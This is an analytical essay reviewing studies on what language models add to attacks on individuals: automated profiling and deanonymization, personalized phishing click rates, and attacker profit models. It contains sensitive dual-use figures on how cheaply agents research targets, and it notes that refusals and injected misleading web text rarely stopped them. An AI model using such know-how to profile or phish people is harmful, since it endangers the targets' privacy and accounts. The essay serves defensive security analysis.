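An old password helps an attacker even if nobody reuses it exactly. In Pal and colleagues' data, using it raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points over guessing from a list of popular passwords, slightly more than the largest gain that PassLLM's figures allow. The baselines differ, since Pal and colleagues' uses no information about the person, while the method compared with PassLLM uses the same personal facts as PassLLM. The results still suggest that an attacker would usually gain more by spending money on a file of old passwords than on a better model.

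Language models most clearly outperform earlier methods against people whose passwords have never leaked, because they make better use of personal facts. However, the attacker must first find those facts for each person.

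## How much cheaper has it become to research a person?

In the cheapest published experiment, software researched a person and wrote them an email for about three cents. The same work takes a skilled person at least seven minutes. The price of a detailed profile has fallen much less. Producing one automatically costs up to $3, while a less detailed one made by hand costs about $6 at $20 an hour. The software also does worse with people who have little information online or share a name with many others. Most of what it finds is about people's work, which is more useful for writing to someone than for guessing their password.

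### What a person's time costs

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) gave a senior security researcher five minutes to read up on each of 100 employees of a German university and two minutes to write each of them an email. The 100 emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes. Czybik and colleagues set the seven-minute limit, so careful work may well take longer.

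Heiding, Lermen and colleagues timed fuller research in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), the journal version of their 2024 paper. Two of them gathered by hand as much information as their software usually found, then wrote the email. On average, the research took about 23.5 minutes and the writing another 10, or about 34 minutes in all. They did this for only four people, so the average could easily be several minutes off. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues report an experiment in which human experts spent about 18 minutes on each person and found 15 facts on average, all of them correct.

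At $20 an hour, the wage in the earlier examples, the research alone costs $1.67 per person in the first of these experiments, $7.82 in the second and $6.08 in the third. Many attackers pay less. Heiding and colleagues put the global average wage at $2.25 an hour, which lowers the three figures to 19, 88 and 68 cents.

IBM's security testers need much longer, about 16 hours for one high-quality phishing email, according to The Decoder. ChatGPT wrote one in five minutes. But the testers tailored their email to a company, so the same email can go to its whole staff, and the 16 hours are not the time needed per person.

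Criminals' prices are another measure of what human work costs. Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019), in *Hack for Hire*, posed as customers and asked 27 services to break into the Gmail accounts of fictitious people. Only five services tried, and the successful jobs cost between $100 and $460. One service raised its advertised price for a Gmail account from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018.

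Those prices cover the whole job, and research was probably a small part of it. Services that failed did not ask for payment, so the price of a successful job had to cover the failures. Some also charged more once they learned that an account had a second login step. Only two of the five services used any details about the target, and in three of the four cases where they did, they had first asked the customer for information. The researchers had put all of it on a public website, but even at $300 an account, the services apparently preferred not to look it up themselves.

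### What the software costs

Czybik and colleagues' software takes an email address, searches the web, uses language models to condense the first five results into a short profile, and writes an email to match. Processing 4,010 people took about 50 hours on one graphics card, or 45 seconds each. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $100. Search fees added $20, bringing the total to three cents per person. (The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, $150 for 3,310 people, or 4.5 cents each.) Extracting the facts and writing the profiles took nearly 30 of the 50 hours, so the research alone, including search fees, cost about two cents per person.

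The software was nine times faster than the human researcher and cost about a tenth as much per hour as someone paid $20 an hour, which made it almost 80 times cheaper overall. Compared with someone paid $2.25 an hour, it was about nine times cheaper.

The three cents cover only searching and computing, not the time Czybik and colleagues spent building the system, comparing models and training one of them to write better emails. They also exclude the list of addresses, which the attacker must already have. Sending cost the researchers little because they used the university's existing phishing-training platform, and the university's spam filter let their messages through. A criminal would have to pay for sending. Failed deliveries matter less, since 96 percent of the personalized emails arrived.

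People clicked on the expensive handmade emails more than twice as often as the cheap ones. This may be partly because the researchers used fairly small models on their own hardware. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles.

Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email for the language models and estimate another cent for the web domains that senders have to keep replacing. In their profit calculation, they assume that each email takes 30 minutes of an expert's time, or one minute with the software. The 30 minutes roughly match what they measured, but they chose the one-minute figure themselves because the automated process needs no human time.

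Unlike Czybik and colleagues, they estimate the cost of development, at $16,120 for 260 hours of work at $62 an hour. This fixed cost comes to about $4 per person for 4,010 people, which is more than the $2.33 cost of seven minutes of work at $20 an hour. For 100,000 people, it comes to 16 cents each. An attacker with a few thousand targets could therefore lose money by building such a system, unless they already had one or could reuse it.

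Automated profiles also contain mistakes. Heiding and colleagues graded their software's profiles and found that 88 percent were accurate and sufficient, 8 percent described the right person but contained little of use, and 4 percent described somebody else. They produced only 51 personalized emails this way, so 4 percent is one or two people. Checking the emails would catch some mistakes, but looking over one that needed no changes took them about a minute, which costs 33 cents at $20 an hour, eight times what the models cost. An attacker who wants to spend only a few cents per email therefore has to send some with mistakes.

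Deeper research costs far more. Chen and colleagues built an agent, a program in which a language model decides what to search for next until it has a detailed profile. With the three strongest models, it found between 70 and 101 facts per person in 5 to 21 minutes, and 79 to 93 percent of them were correct. The researchers give a price for only one of these models, which found 96 facts in 21 minutes and cost less than $3 per person.

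| Task | By hand | Cost at $20 an hour | Cost at $2.25 an hour | By software, without development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short profile and email (Czybik and colleagues) | 7 minutes | $2.33 | $0.26 | $0.03 |
| Fuller profile and email (Heiding and colleagues) | 34 minutes | $11.21 | $1.26 | $0.05 |
| Detailed profile, no email (Chen and colleagues) | 18 minutes | $6.08 | $0.68 | Up to $3 |

The last row shows that software is not always cheaper. Someone paid the global average wage could research a person for less than a quarter of what the agent might cost, but would find only 15 facts, compared with the agent's 96. The cost per fact is about the same, three or four cents. The agent's clear advantages are that it can research thousands of people at once and needs no training or supervision.

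### What software can find out about someone

Personal information on the web is mostly buried in ordinary text, which older software searched using fixed patterns and keywords. In *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on extracting eight kinds of information from profiles, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, and found that they did better than the older methods. Accuracy still varies with the type of information. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, cites a system by Kim and colleagues that collected email addresses with 95.9 percent accuracy but phone numbers with only 71.4 percent.

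Language models can also infer facts that people never wrote down. Chen and colleagues give the example of a blogger who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can conclude that the blogger lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns, and is between 45 and 50. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) showed that models could infer people's location, occupation and income from their posts with high accuracy, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). A skilled investigator might have noticed everything the models did, but the models did the work much more cheaply. In 2025, Du and colleagues reported 85 to 92 percent accuracy for a system that profiles the owners of pseudonymous accounts.

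Chen and colleagues tested how much an agent could find out about a person from a full name and an employer or university. Models without web access got almost nothing right, so the facts came from the web, not from the models' training. The first test used 30 computer scientists, whose work leaves an unusually large public record. In a second test, on 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, the agent found about 68 facts on each person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92 percent of them. However, about half the participants were scholars, and the researchers regard the results as a likely upper bound.

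The agent combined location tags and restaurant posts to work out one volunteer's weekly commute, where the family lived and roughly how much money the person had to spend. The volunteer confirmed all of it. This bears on one of Herley's objections, that an attacker can't tell from outside who is worth attacking, but it is a single case. If one person in 10,000 were worth attacking, as in Herley's example, profiling everyone at $3 each would cost $30,000 for every suitable victim.

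Attackers may also want to know what a person writes under another name. Anna might say more about herself on a dog owners' forum, where she uses a nickname, than anywhere under her own name. Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify the people behind such accounts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the agent's answers. They then removed everything that identified the users directly. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67 percent) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each account cost between $1 and $4 to investigate, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

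Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts in public are easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. In two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified only 25 to 52 percent. Lermen and colleagues also tested it on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Li had earlier identified six of 24 scientists in the same collection. Lermen and colleagues say the work would take a person hours, but they didn't time anyone.

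Countermeasures have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues placed text on a web page to mislead any language model that reads it, and this made strong models no better than the older methods. The same kind of defense disrupted at most 0.23 percent of attempts by Chen and colleagues' agent. They attribute the difference to the agent splitting the work into many small steps. Refusals were not much of an obstacle either. The three strongest models declined 3 to 30 percent of the profiles in the first test, and the model in the volunteer test declined none. Heiding and colleagues' models never refused to research anyone.

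### Who and what is still hard to find

In Czybik and colleagues' study, the software found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of 7,741 university employees, or 51.8 percent. A more thorough search might have raised the share, since the software read only the first five search results and skipped pages that require a login. The share is probably lower in most other groups, though, because universities list their staff online and publicize their research, while many employers publish only a few names.

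A little information may be enough for an email. The third of employees with the shortest profiles clicked about twice as often as the third with the longest. Identifying someone takes more information. Another of Lermen and colleagues' tests matched Reddit accounts by the films their owners discussed. With its threshold set so that nine in ten of its answers were right, the software found 3.1 percent of people whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more.

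Common names also make it harder to find the right person, a problem the profiling experiments mostly avoided. Heiding and colleagues' participants gave their university and field when they signed up, which the researchers say made it easy to find the right person. Chen and colleagues supplied an affiliation along with each name. Czybik and colleagues started from email addresses, which normally belong to one person, and gave more weight to pages where the address appeared, but some of their profiles still mixed up people with similar names. An attacker with only a list of names would make more such mistakes, but the experiments don't show how many more.

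Common names are also a persistent challenge for programs that screen people for reports of financial crime, according to *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026), because a program may merge two people into one or fail to notice that two spellings belong to the same person. Matching also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, their software found 68 percent of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55 percent among 89,000, again with nine in ten answers right. They project about 45 percent for a million accounts.

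The wrong person's details make a message less credible, and they use up some of a guesser's few tries.

Guessing passwords also depends on different facts. An attacker who has someone's name and email address already has much of the personal information that appeared most often in the Chinese railway passwords. Research could add the birthdate and less predictable facts, such as a pet's name. But Chen and colleagues' agent mostly found people's accomplishments and their accounts on other sites, followed by facts about their careers. Two of the 17 kinds of information that people considered most sensitive almost never turned up, because hardly anyone posts them. Czybik and colleagues' profiles covered details such as interests and affiliations, and the emails based on them were mainly about conferences, collaborations and seminars. None of these researchers checked whether the facts they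 collected appeared in anyone's password.

Finding out about Otto would probably cost more than two cents. Anna's pictures of him are on social media, and Czybik and colleagues' software read only the text of pages that open without a login. Chen and colleagues' agent follows links to social media accounts and examines photographs, so it might find him, but a full profile costs up to $3. Profiling the million dog owners in the earlier example this way could cost up to $3 million, while looking up the names by hand would cost about $1.7 million. Software that looked only for pets would cost less, but the price would depend on how much it had to read before it found each dog or stopped searching.

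## Does phishing personalized by a language model work better?

People click on phishing emails more often when a language model has personalized them, but the size of the increase varies between experiments. In the largest test, 10.4 percent of the university employees who received such an email clicked, against 3.9 percent for generic emails. But the two groups differed, and among comparable people personalization slightly less than doubled the click rate. Emails that a security researcher wrote by hand had more than twice the click rate of the model's. In a smaller experiment, emails written by software and by people did equally well. Both experiments measured clicks, and probably far fewer people go on to type in a password.

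### An experiment with 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be recorded.

The researchers then split the volunteers at random into four groups. One received a generic message adapted from real spam, and another received an email that the researchers, as human experts, wrote themselves. The other two groups received emails from the software, which researched each person and wrote the text with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For one of these groups, two researchers checked every email and improved it where they saw a need.

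| Email | Clicks | Click rate | Range that fits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Software alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Software with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

Heiding and colleagues published the percentages, and most of the counts follow from them. The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated with their method.

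Chance can't explain the gap between the generic email and the rest. The evidence that software and people do equally well is much weaker, because with about 25 volunteers in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. Heiding and colleagues chose the sample size to detect large effects, which is reasonable for comparing phishing with spam but not for showing that two good methods are equal.

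The human experts wrote a single email for their whole group. It suited people at universities and addressed each recipient by name, but it used nothing else about them. We therefore can't tell from the result how the software compares with a person who researches each target. The result does suggest that one well-aimed email did about as well as dozens of individually researched ones. Heiding and colleagues expect such an email to fail with a more varied audience, since everyone in their sample was a student, a researcher or otherwise tied to a university. If they are right, the software's main advantage is that it can suit many kinds of recipient, and knowing a great deal about each one may matter less.

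A formatting error makes the result for the experts' email even harder to interpret. It affected the link in 11 of the 24 emails, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the other 13, five did, or 38 percent. The researchers warn that the difference may be chance. If it isn't, the experts' email would have done worse than the software's without the error.

The software's emails produced 14 clicks with human help and 14 without, so the help had no measurable effect. The researchers changed the text of 48 percent of the emails they checked, usually by no more than a few words.

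The gap in click rates between phishing emails written by models and by people narrowed across this group's two experiments, mostly because the human-written emails did worse. In the earlier experiment, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024) tested emails on 112 participants. Up to 44 percent clicked when GPT-4 wrote the email, and up to 79 percent when people wrote it with a method based on psychological research. In the newer experiment, the rate was about 10 points higher for model-written emails and about 25 points lower for human-written ones, but the volunteers and emails were also different. In its December 2024 preprint, Heiding and colleagues predicted that models would soon deceive better than human experts. The researchers' own grading suggests that the writing did improve, since they would have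 left 71 percent of the 2024 emails unchanged, compared with 25 percent a year earlier. However, every 2023 figure in that comparison is a multiple of 25 percent, so those figures may be based on as few as four emails.

### A field test on 7,741 employees

Czybik and colleagues ran their test on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, which regularly sends its staff simulated phishing as training. Their software found nothing about 3,731 of them, so those people could only receive a generic email. From the other 4,010, the researchers randomly picked 100 to receive emails written by hand and 600 to receive generic ones. They sent the remaining 3,310 an email personalized by the software.

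A senior security researcher wrote 100 of the emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each and using the same kind of public information as the software. One of the two generic emails was a template from the university's earlier training, and GPT-4o wrote the other.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by software | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
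| Personalized by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The published rates come from both of the last two columns. Czybik and colleagues say that they count clicks as a share of delivered emails, but they do so for only three of the four kinds. Their 10.0 percent for the software's emails is a share of those sent, and it would be 10.4 percent of those delivered. They kept the 10.0 percent figure in the final version, published in the USENIX Security proceedings in August 2026.

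Czybik and colleagues report that personalization raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74. This compares all personalized emails, including the 100 that a person wrote, with all generic ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work, gives a factor of 2.4, which matches a 10.0 percent click rate divided by the 4.1 percent rate for the human-written generic email. Counting only delivered emails that the software wrote gives a factor of 2.6.

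All three numbers probably overstate what personalization achieved, because the software had found nothing about most of the people who received generic emails. Those people clicked less often (112 of 3,106, or 3.6 percent). Some of them may have left the university or seldom read their email, and a larger share of the emails to them never arrived. The researchers foresaw this problem and also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Of the 547 who received one, 32 clicked, or 5.9 percent. The software's 10.4 percent click rate is 1.8 times that, but with only 32 clicks in the comparison group, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5.

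A 1.8-fold gain is much smaller than the 4.5-fold gain that Herley took from an older experiment for his calculations, or the 4.7-fold gain among Heiding and colleagues' volunteers. It still more than pays for three cents of research, provided a click is worth something.

The handwritten emails did 2.3 times as well as the software's. Because the sample was only a hundred emails, their underlying rate could be anywhere from 17 to 33 percent, but even 17 percent is well above the software's rate.

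### Why the two experiments disagree

Emails written by software drew clicks from 54 percent of recipients in Heiding and colleagues' experiment and 10 percent in Czybik and colleagues'. Much of the difference has to do with what recipients expected. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up for emails tailored to them. Czybik and colleagues' university required them to brief staff a week before the first email. The briefing announced phishing training without giving dates, and told people to delete suspicious emails and not to click even if they thought a message was part of the exercise. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment by Baillon and others in which unwarned people clicked more often.

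The generic emails give a rough idea of how much the setting mattered. Volunteers clicked on them about three times as often as the Braunschweig staff did, and on the software's emails five times as often. If the setting tripled all clicking, something else accounts for the rest of the difference, perhaps the stronger models, the fuller profiles, or the fact that the volunteers were expecting personal emails in particular. But the volunteers' rate for generic emails comes from three clicks, so this estimate of the setting's effect is little more than a guess.

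BIFOLD suggests that the true effect is larger than the Braunschweig test found, because the software used simple models and the staff had been trained and knew about the exercise. This is a good argument that the click rate would be higher, but a less convincing one that the advantage over generic phishing would be larger, since a warning also reduces clicks on generic emails. Czybik and colleagues think that training had taught the staff to recognize standard phishing in particular. If so, untrained people would click more on both kinds, and the gap between the two might even be narrower.

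Someone like Anna Berg has neither signed up for tailored emails nor been warned the week before. Her chance of clicking on one that reaches her inbox probably lies between the two results, which is a wide range.

Differences in the models used also help explain why the studies disagree about whether software matches people. Czybik and colleagues ran models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on their own hardware, partly to protect the employees' privacy and partly because a criminal might want to avoid a commercial service. Heiding and colleagues used two of the strongest commercial models of 2024. Neither study tested models as capable as those available at the end of 2026, so both probably understate how well software can now perform.

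The human-written emails differed even more. In Braunschweig one person wrote all 100 emails, a separate one for each target, whereas the experts in the volunteer study wrote one email for everybody. We don't know whether another security researcher, or an ordinary criminal, would have done as well as that person. The 24.2 percent is the result of one skilled person working quickly, and there is no reason a model couldn't exceed it, although Czybik and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on what better models could reach.

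*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), a study from Brigham Young University, compared GPT-4 with weaker human writers. GPT-4 and 99 students received the same facts about volunteers and the same instructions for writing text messages to them. The students had studied phishing or deception in class and had 15 minutes to write up to four messages. The researchers discarded the poor ones, then showed 24 of the volunteers 12 messages each, half from GPT-4 and half from students. Each volunteer ranked the messages and marked the point above which a message would have deceived them.

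When the university publicized the research in September 2026, the Utah news outlet KSL reported success rates of 28 percent for the model and 21 percent for people in *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*. If those are shares of the messages that volunteers placed above their own mark, they come to about 40 messages for the model and 30 for people. Messages that drew on people's jobs were the most convincing. When volunteers were asked which messages a machine had written, they were right 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

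Nobody in this study received a real message or clicked on anything, and people may misjudge what would fool them. The students wrote their messages in early 2023, so the model is old too. Still, the study helps explain why the two larger experiments disagreed. A model beat students who had about four minutes per message, and smaller models lost to a senior researcher who had seven. Whether a model writes better phishing than a person depends on who the attacker could otherwise have used, and few criminals can get help from a senior security researcher.

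### Why people with more public information clicked less

Surprisingly, Czybik and colleagues found that software wrote less convincing emails when it had more information about the recipient. They divided the people who had public information available into three groups of nearly equal size by the length of the profile the software had written about them.

| Length of profile | Clicked on personalized email | Clicked on generic email | Factor |
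|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Middle third | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Longest third | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |

For the people with the longest profiles, personalizing the email made almost no difference.

Czybik and colleagues concluded that the models made emails less specific to the person when given more material. They compared the wording of the source material, the profiles and the finished emails. Models given little material repeated the few facts they had, while models given a lot paraphrased, dropped details and drifted away from the subject.

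Their measurements support this only in part. The share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 18 percent for the two groups with shorter profiles and 17 percent for the longest, a tiny difference compared with the halving of the click rate. On another measure, how closely a profile kept to the wording of its sources, the middle group resembled the longest group more than the shortest, yet its members clicked almost as often as those with the shortest profiles. The researchers could have tested the explanation directly by cutting some of the long profiles down to a few facts and checking whether clicks recovered, but they didn't.

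The explanation may lie with the recipients instead. At a university, the people with the most public information are probably senior researchers, who get a lot of unsolicited email about their work and may be quick to delete it. They would also notice small mistakes about their field, and a long profile contains more facts that could be wrong. But they clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else with public information, which suggests that they weren't more careful in general. Ten clicks per group is too few to tell. Czybik and colleagues don't report how the three groups responded to the handwritten emails, which might have helped, although each group would have had only about 33 recipients.

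Francia and colleagues found that wrong or vague details arouse suspicion, which fits either explanation. However, their participants knew that every message was simulated.

The finding weakens an attacker's case for paying for detailed research. In Braunschweig the cheapest profiles produced the best results, and among the 101 volunteers, individually researched emails did no better than one that suited the whole group. The human researcher in Braunschweig did far better than the software when given the same kind of information, so how a writer uses the facts seems to matter more than how many there are. Stronger models might use long profiles better, and the pattern could then disappear.

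### A click is not a password

In both large experiments, a click led to a harmless page. The Braunschweig staff saw a notice that the email was a training exercise, and the volunteers saw a survey. A real attacker would have shown them a counterfeit login page, and the attack could still have failed there. The person might close the page, type an old password, or have MFA on the account. Some people click out of curiosity without intending to type anything.

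The best recent figures on what people do after clicking come from *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, a report by Pistachio, which sells phishing training. The report draws on 2,473,158 simulated attacks sent to 1,288 organizations over 12 months, but its findings come from the 648 organizations with a complete year of records, which have 123,692 users. On the first simulation, before any training could take effect, 1.57 percent of users, or about 1,900 people, gave up their login details.

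Pistachio's summary doesn't give the click rate for the same simulation, so the share of clickers who then gave up a password has to be estimated. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9 percent of recipients in Braunschweig and 11.5 percent of Heiding and colleagues' volunteers. If Pistachio's users clicked at a rate between those two, roughly one in seven to two in five of those who clicked handed over their details. If the same shares applied to the software's 10.4 percent click rate in Braunschweig, an attacker who reached 1,000 inboxes would get about 104 clicks and between 14 and 42 passwords.

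That is 1.4 to 4.2 percent of the people reached. Pal and colleagues' program guessed 6.0 percent of the Cornell passwords in 100 tries, but it needed an old password for every person, while a phisher needs only an email address. The phishing estimate also assumes that people who click on a personalized email are as likely to type in a password as people who click on any other. They might be more likely to, since they already believed the email, or the counterfeit page might put them off just as often.

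In Pistachio's data, 30.27 percent of software developers and 28.53 percent of IT staff clicked on at least one simulation over the year, and the rates for whole departments ranged from 26.35 to 41.31 percent. Because these figures cover many emails, they are compatible with a low click rate per email. Someone who clicks on 3 percent of such messages at random has a 31 percent chance of clicking on at least one of twelve. Comparing the yearly figures with the 1.57 percent from a single simulation would therefore greatly exaggerate the gap between clicks and passwords.

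The company also has something to sell, and its summary argues that customers need continuous testing that adapts to each user. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026), a report in the trade publication SecurityWeek, repeats the company's recommendation to measure surrendered logins and reports of suspicious emails as well as clicks. The advice is sound regardless of its source. Pistachio found that click and leak rates peaked around the sixth month, when its simulations were hardest, so a click rate partly reflects the difficulty of the test. By the end of the year, users were reporting suspicious emails nearly twice as often as they clicked, and even one early report can warn an organization before other recipients open the message.

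Heiding and colleagues say they didn't measure what happens after a click but want to. To estimate profits, they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, where 0.6 to 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry.

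## When does personalizing an attack pay?

Personalizing phishing emails with software pays if the attacker sends enough of them. Heiding and colleagues put the break-even point between 2,832 and 45,860 people. With the click rate from the Braunschweig test, their formula gives a break-even point of about 16,300 people in the best case, and in the worst case the attacker loses money on every email. Targeted guessing is harder to make profitable because services limit login attempts per account, and language models don't make those attempts cheaper.

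### The profit model

Heiding and colleagues calculate what an attacker has left from each person after paying for the email and for their own time:

profit per target = (click rate × conversion rate × income per success) − running cost − labor

For fully automated emails, they use a click rate of 53.8 percent and an income of $136 per success. Each email costs five cents to produce and send, plus just under four cents for one minute of labor at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour. They try conversion rates of 7.9, 2.35 and 0.6 percent.

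At the middle conversion rate, the expected income is 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72 per target. Subtracting costs of almost nine cents leaves a profit of $1.63. Dividing the one-time $16,120 cost of building the software by the profit per target gives a break-even size of 9,878 people. The break-even size is 2,832 people at the highest conversion rate and 45,860 at the lowest. (The paper's discussion gives 2,859 instead of 2,832, probably a leftover from a calculation with a higher wage.) Because the formula includes the attacker's time as a cost, an attacker who breaks even earns as much as someone in an ordinary job at $2.25 an hour.

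The 53.8 percent click rate comes from only 26 volunteers. Heiding and colleagues discuss how their results would change with the conversion rate, the income per success and the cost of development, but they never vary the click rate. A field test by Czybik and colleagues found a click rate of 10.0 percent of the 3,310 emails sent. A share of emails sent is the right measure here, since an attacker also pays for emails that never arrive. The right half of the table shows the formula's results with this rate and all other inputs unchanged, a calculation neither team made.

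| Conversion rate | Profit per target at 53.8% clicks | Break-even size | Profit per target at 10.0% clicks | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | $5.69 | 2,832 | $0.99 | about 16,300 |
| 2.35% | $1.63 | 9,878 | $0.23 | about 69,500 |
| 0.6% | $0.35 | 45,860 | −$0.006 | none |

The two click rates come from very different groups, neither of them typical. The right-hand figures therefore test how much the published result depends on one input and are not a better forecast.

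At the lowest conversion rate, the attacker loses about half a cent per email, so a larger campaign increases the loss. That result is fragile, because a click rate of 10.7 percent would be enough to cover the costs. If the minute of labor were also dropped from the costs, since the automated process doesn't need it, the attacker would make about three cents per email and break even at roughly 510,000 people.

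The same minute costs 58 cents for an attacker who could earn the average American wage of $34.55 an hour. At the field click rate, the attack would then cover its costs only at the highest conversion rate.

The software's Braunschweig emails drew 330 clicks, which would have brought in about $270 at the lowest conversion rate, $1,050 at the middle one and $3,550 at the highest. The emails cost about $100 to research and write. BIFOLD concludes that such attacks are viable even for criminals with small budgets. That is fair for the running costs, but someone who had paid $16,120 for the software would need about five campaigns of this size to recover the money at the highest conversion rate, and 21 at the middle one.

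### How the cost of software changes the result

Break-even size is proportional to development cost, so doubling the cost also doubles the break-even size, from about 2,800 to 5,600 people. Heiding and colleagues write that it would rise only "modestly", which understates the increase. Their stronger point is that the attacker pays the development cost once and can reuse the software.

Their estimate of 260 hours comes from their work in 2024, priced at an American machine learning engineer's wage. Language models now write much of the code, so a similar system probably takes far fewer hours to build. If it took a tenth as many, the break-even sizes at the field click rate would fall to about 1,630 and 6,950 people. Hiring a programmer at a lower wage would reduce them further. At the lowest conversion rate there would still be no break-even size, because each email would still lose money.

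Lower model prices would matter less. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which compared five models on 105 emails each, puts the cost of writing one email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents, excluding web research. Even if research and writing were both free, an attacker would save only four cents per email. At the field click rate and the middle conversion rate, that saving would lower the break-even size from 69,500 people to about 59,000.

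### Three weak inputs

The first is the conversion rate. Heiding and colleagues borrowed rates from marketing because they had nothing better, and they acknowledge that phishing rates could be higher or lower. The highest of the borrowed rates is for food and beverages, and the lowest is for real estate.

*Sunrise to Sunset*, a 2020 USENIX Security study, recorded 4.8 million visits by victims to real phishing pages over a year. At least 7.42 percent of the visitors gave up their login details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. This is close to the top of the range Heiding and colleagues use, which suggests their highest conversion rate is more realistic than it looks. At a conversion rate of 7.42 percent, the break-even size would be about 3,000 people at the volunteers' click rate and 17,500 at the field rate.

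The measurement has limits. A fraudulent transaction is a loss to the victim or the bank, but the thief may never receive the money. A few campaigns accounted for 89 percent of the victims, so most did much worse than the average. People who click a link in a personalized email may also behave differently from the visitors to those pages, who came mostly from ordinary phishing.

The second weak input is the $136 income per success. Heiding and colleagues describe it as an average, drawn from industry estimates, that covers stolen logins, fraud and ransomware. The FBI's *2021 Internet Crime Report* lists 323,972 phishing complaints and $44,213,707 in losses, which also works out to $136 per complaint. Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, did the same calculation. The industry figure almost certainly comes from the same FBI data, which would make it the average loss per complaint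 for one type of crime in one year.

The $136 average could be too high or too low for the model. It includes complaints from people who received a phishing email but lost nothing, so it could be too low for the formula, which applies it only to people who lose money. It could also be too high, because the thief receives less than the victim loses whenever a bank reverses the transfer or a money mule takes a cut.

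The figure is also old. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists $215.8 million in losses from 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity), or about $1,127 per complaint. The 2021 report counted spoofing separately. Including it raises the 2021 average to $369, so the average loss roughly tripled in four years.

Heiding and colleagues suggest that the income per success could range from $10 for a low-value stolen login to more than $10,000 for fraud against a company, and that all their results would scale in proportion. Total income would, but profit would not, because costs stay the same. At $10 per success and the field click rate, the attacker would lose money even at the highest conversion rate.

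The third weakness is that the calculation leaves out the labor after the click. Someone has to log in to the account, get past any further checks and move the money, and Heiding and colleagues say that omitting this work probably makes their profit estimates too high. The effect depends on who does the work. At the global average wage, an hour per paying victim would take $2.25 from the $136, while at the American wage, four hours would use up all of it. Money mules are probably a greater expense. If they took half, the break-even size would more than double, as the table shows.

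| Change, at the field click rate of 10.0% | Break-even at 7.9% conversion | At 2.35% | At 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,300 | 69,500 | none |
| Development costs a tenth as much | 1,630 | 6,950 | none |
| No labor per email | 15,700 | 59,800 | 510,000 |
| Half the income per success ($68) | 35,800 | 223,000 | none |
| Average reported loss in 2025 ($1,127) | 1,830 | 6,300 | 27,400 |

Profit is most sensitive when it is small. At the middle conversion rate, halving the income per success more than triples the break-even size, because costs use up more than a quarter of the income before the cut.

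The formula also assumes that the ten-thousandth email is no riskier than the first. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models an attacker who wants to get into one organization unnoticed. Each extra message raises the chance that an employee or a filter will flag the attack. If 3 percent of recipients click, the attacker does best with 26 messages, which give a 28 percent chance of getting in undetected. If AI raises the click rate to 30 percent and makes employees less likely to report the messages, the best number falls to nine and the chance rises to 84 percent. Those rates are assumptions, and an attacker after many small thefts has different aims. But few organizations employ 16,300 people, so an attacker who needs that many targets has to spread the emails over many organizations or risk early detection.

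### Fifty times more profitable than what?

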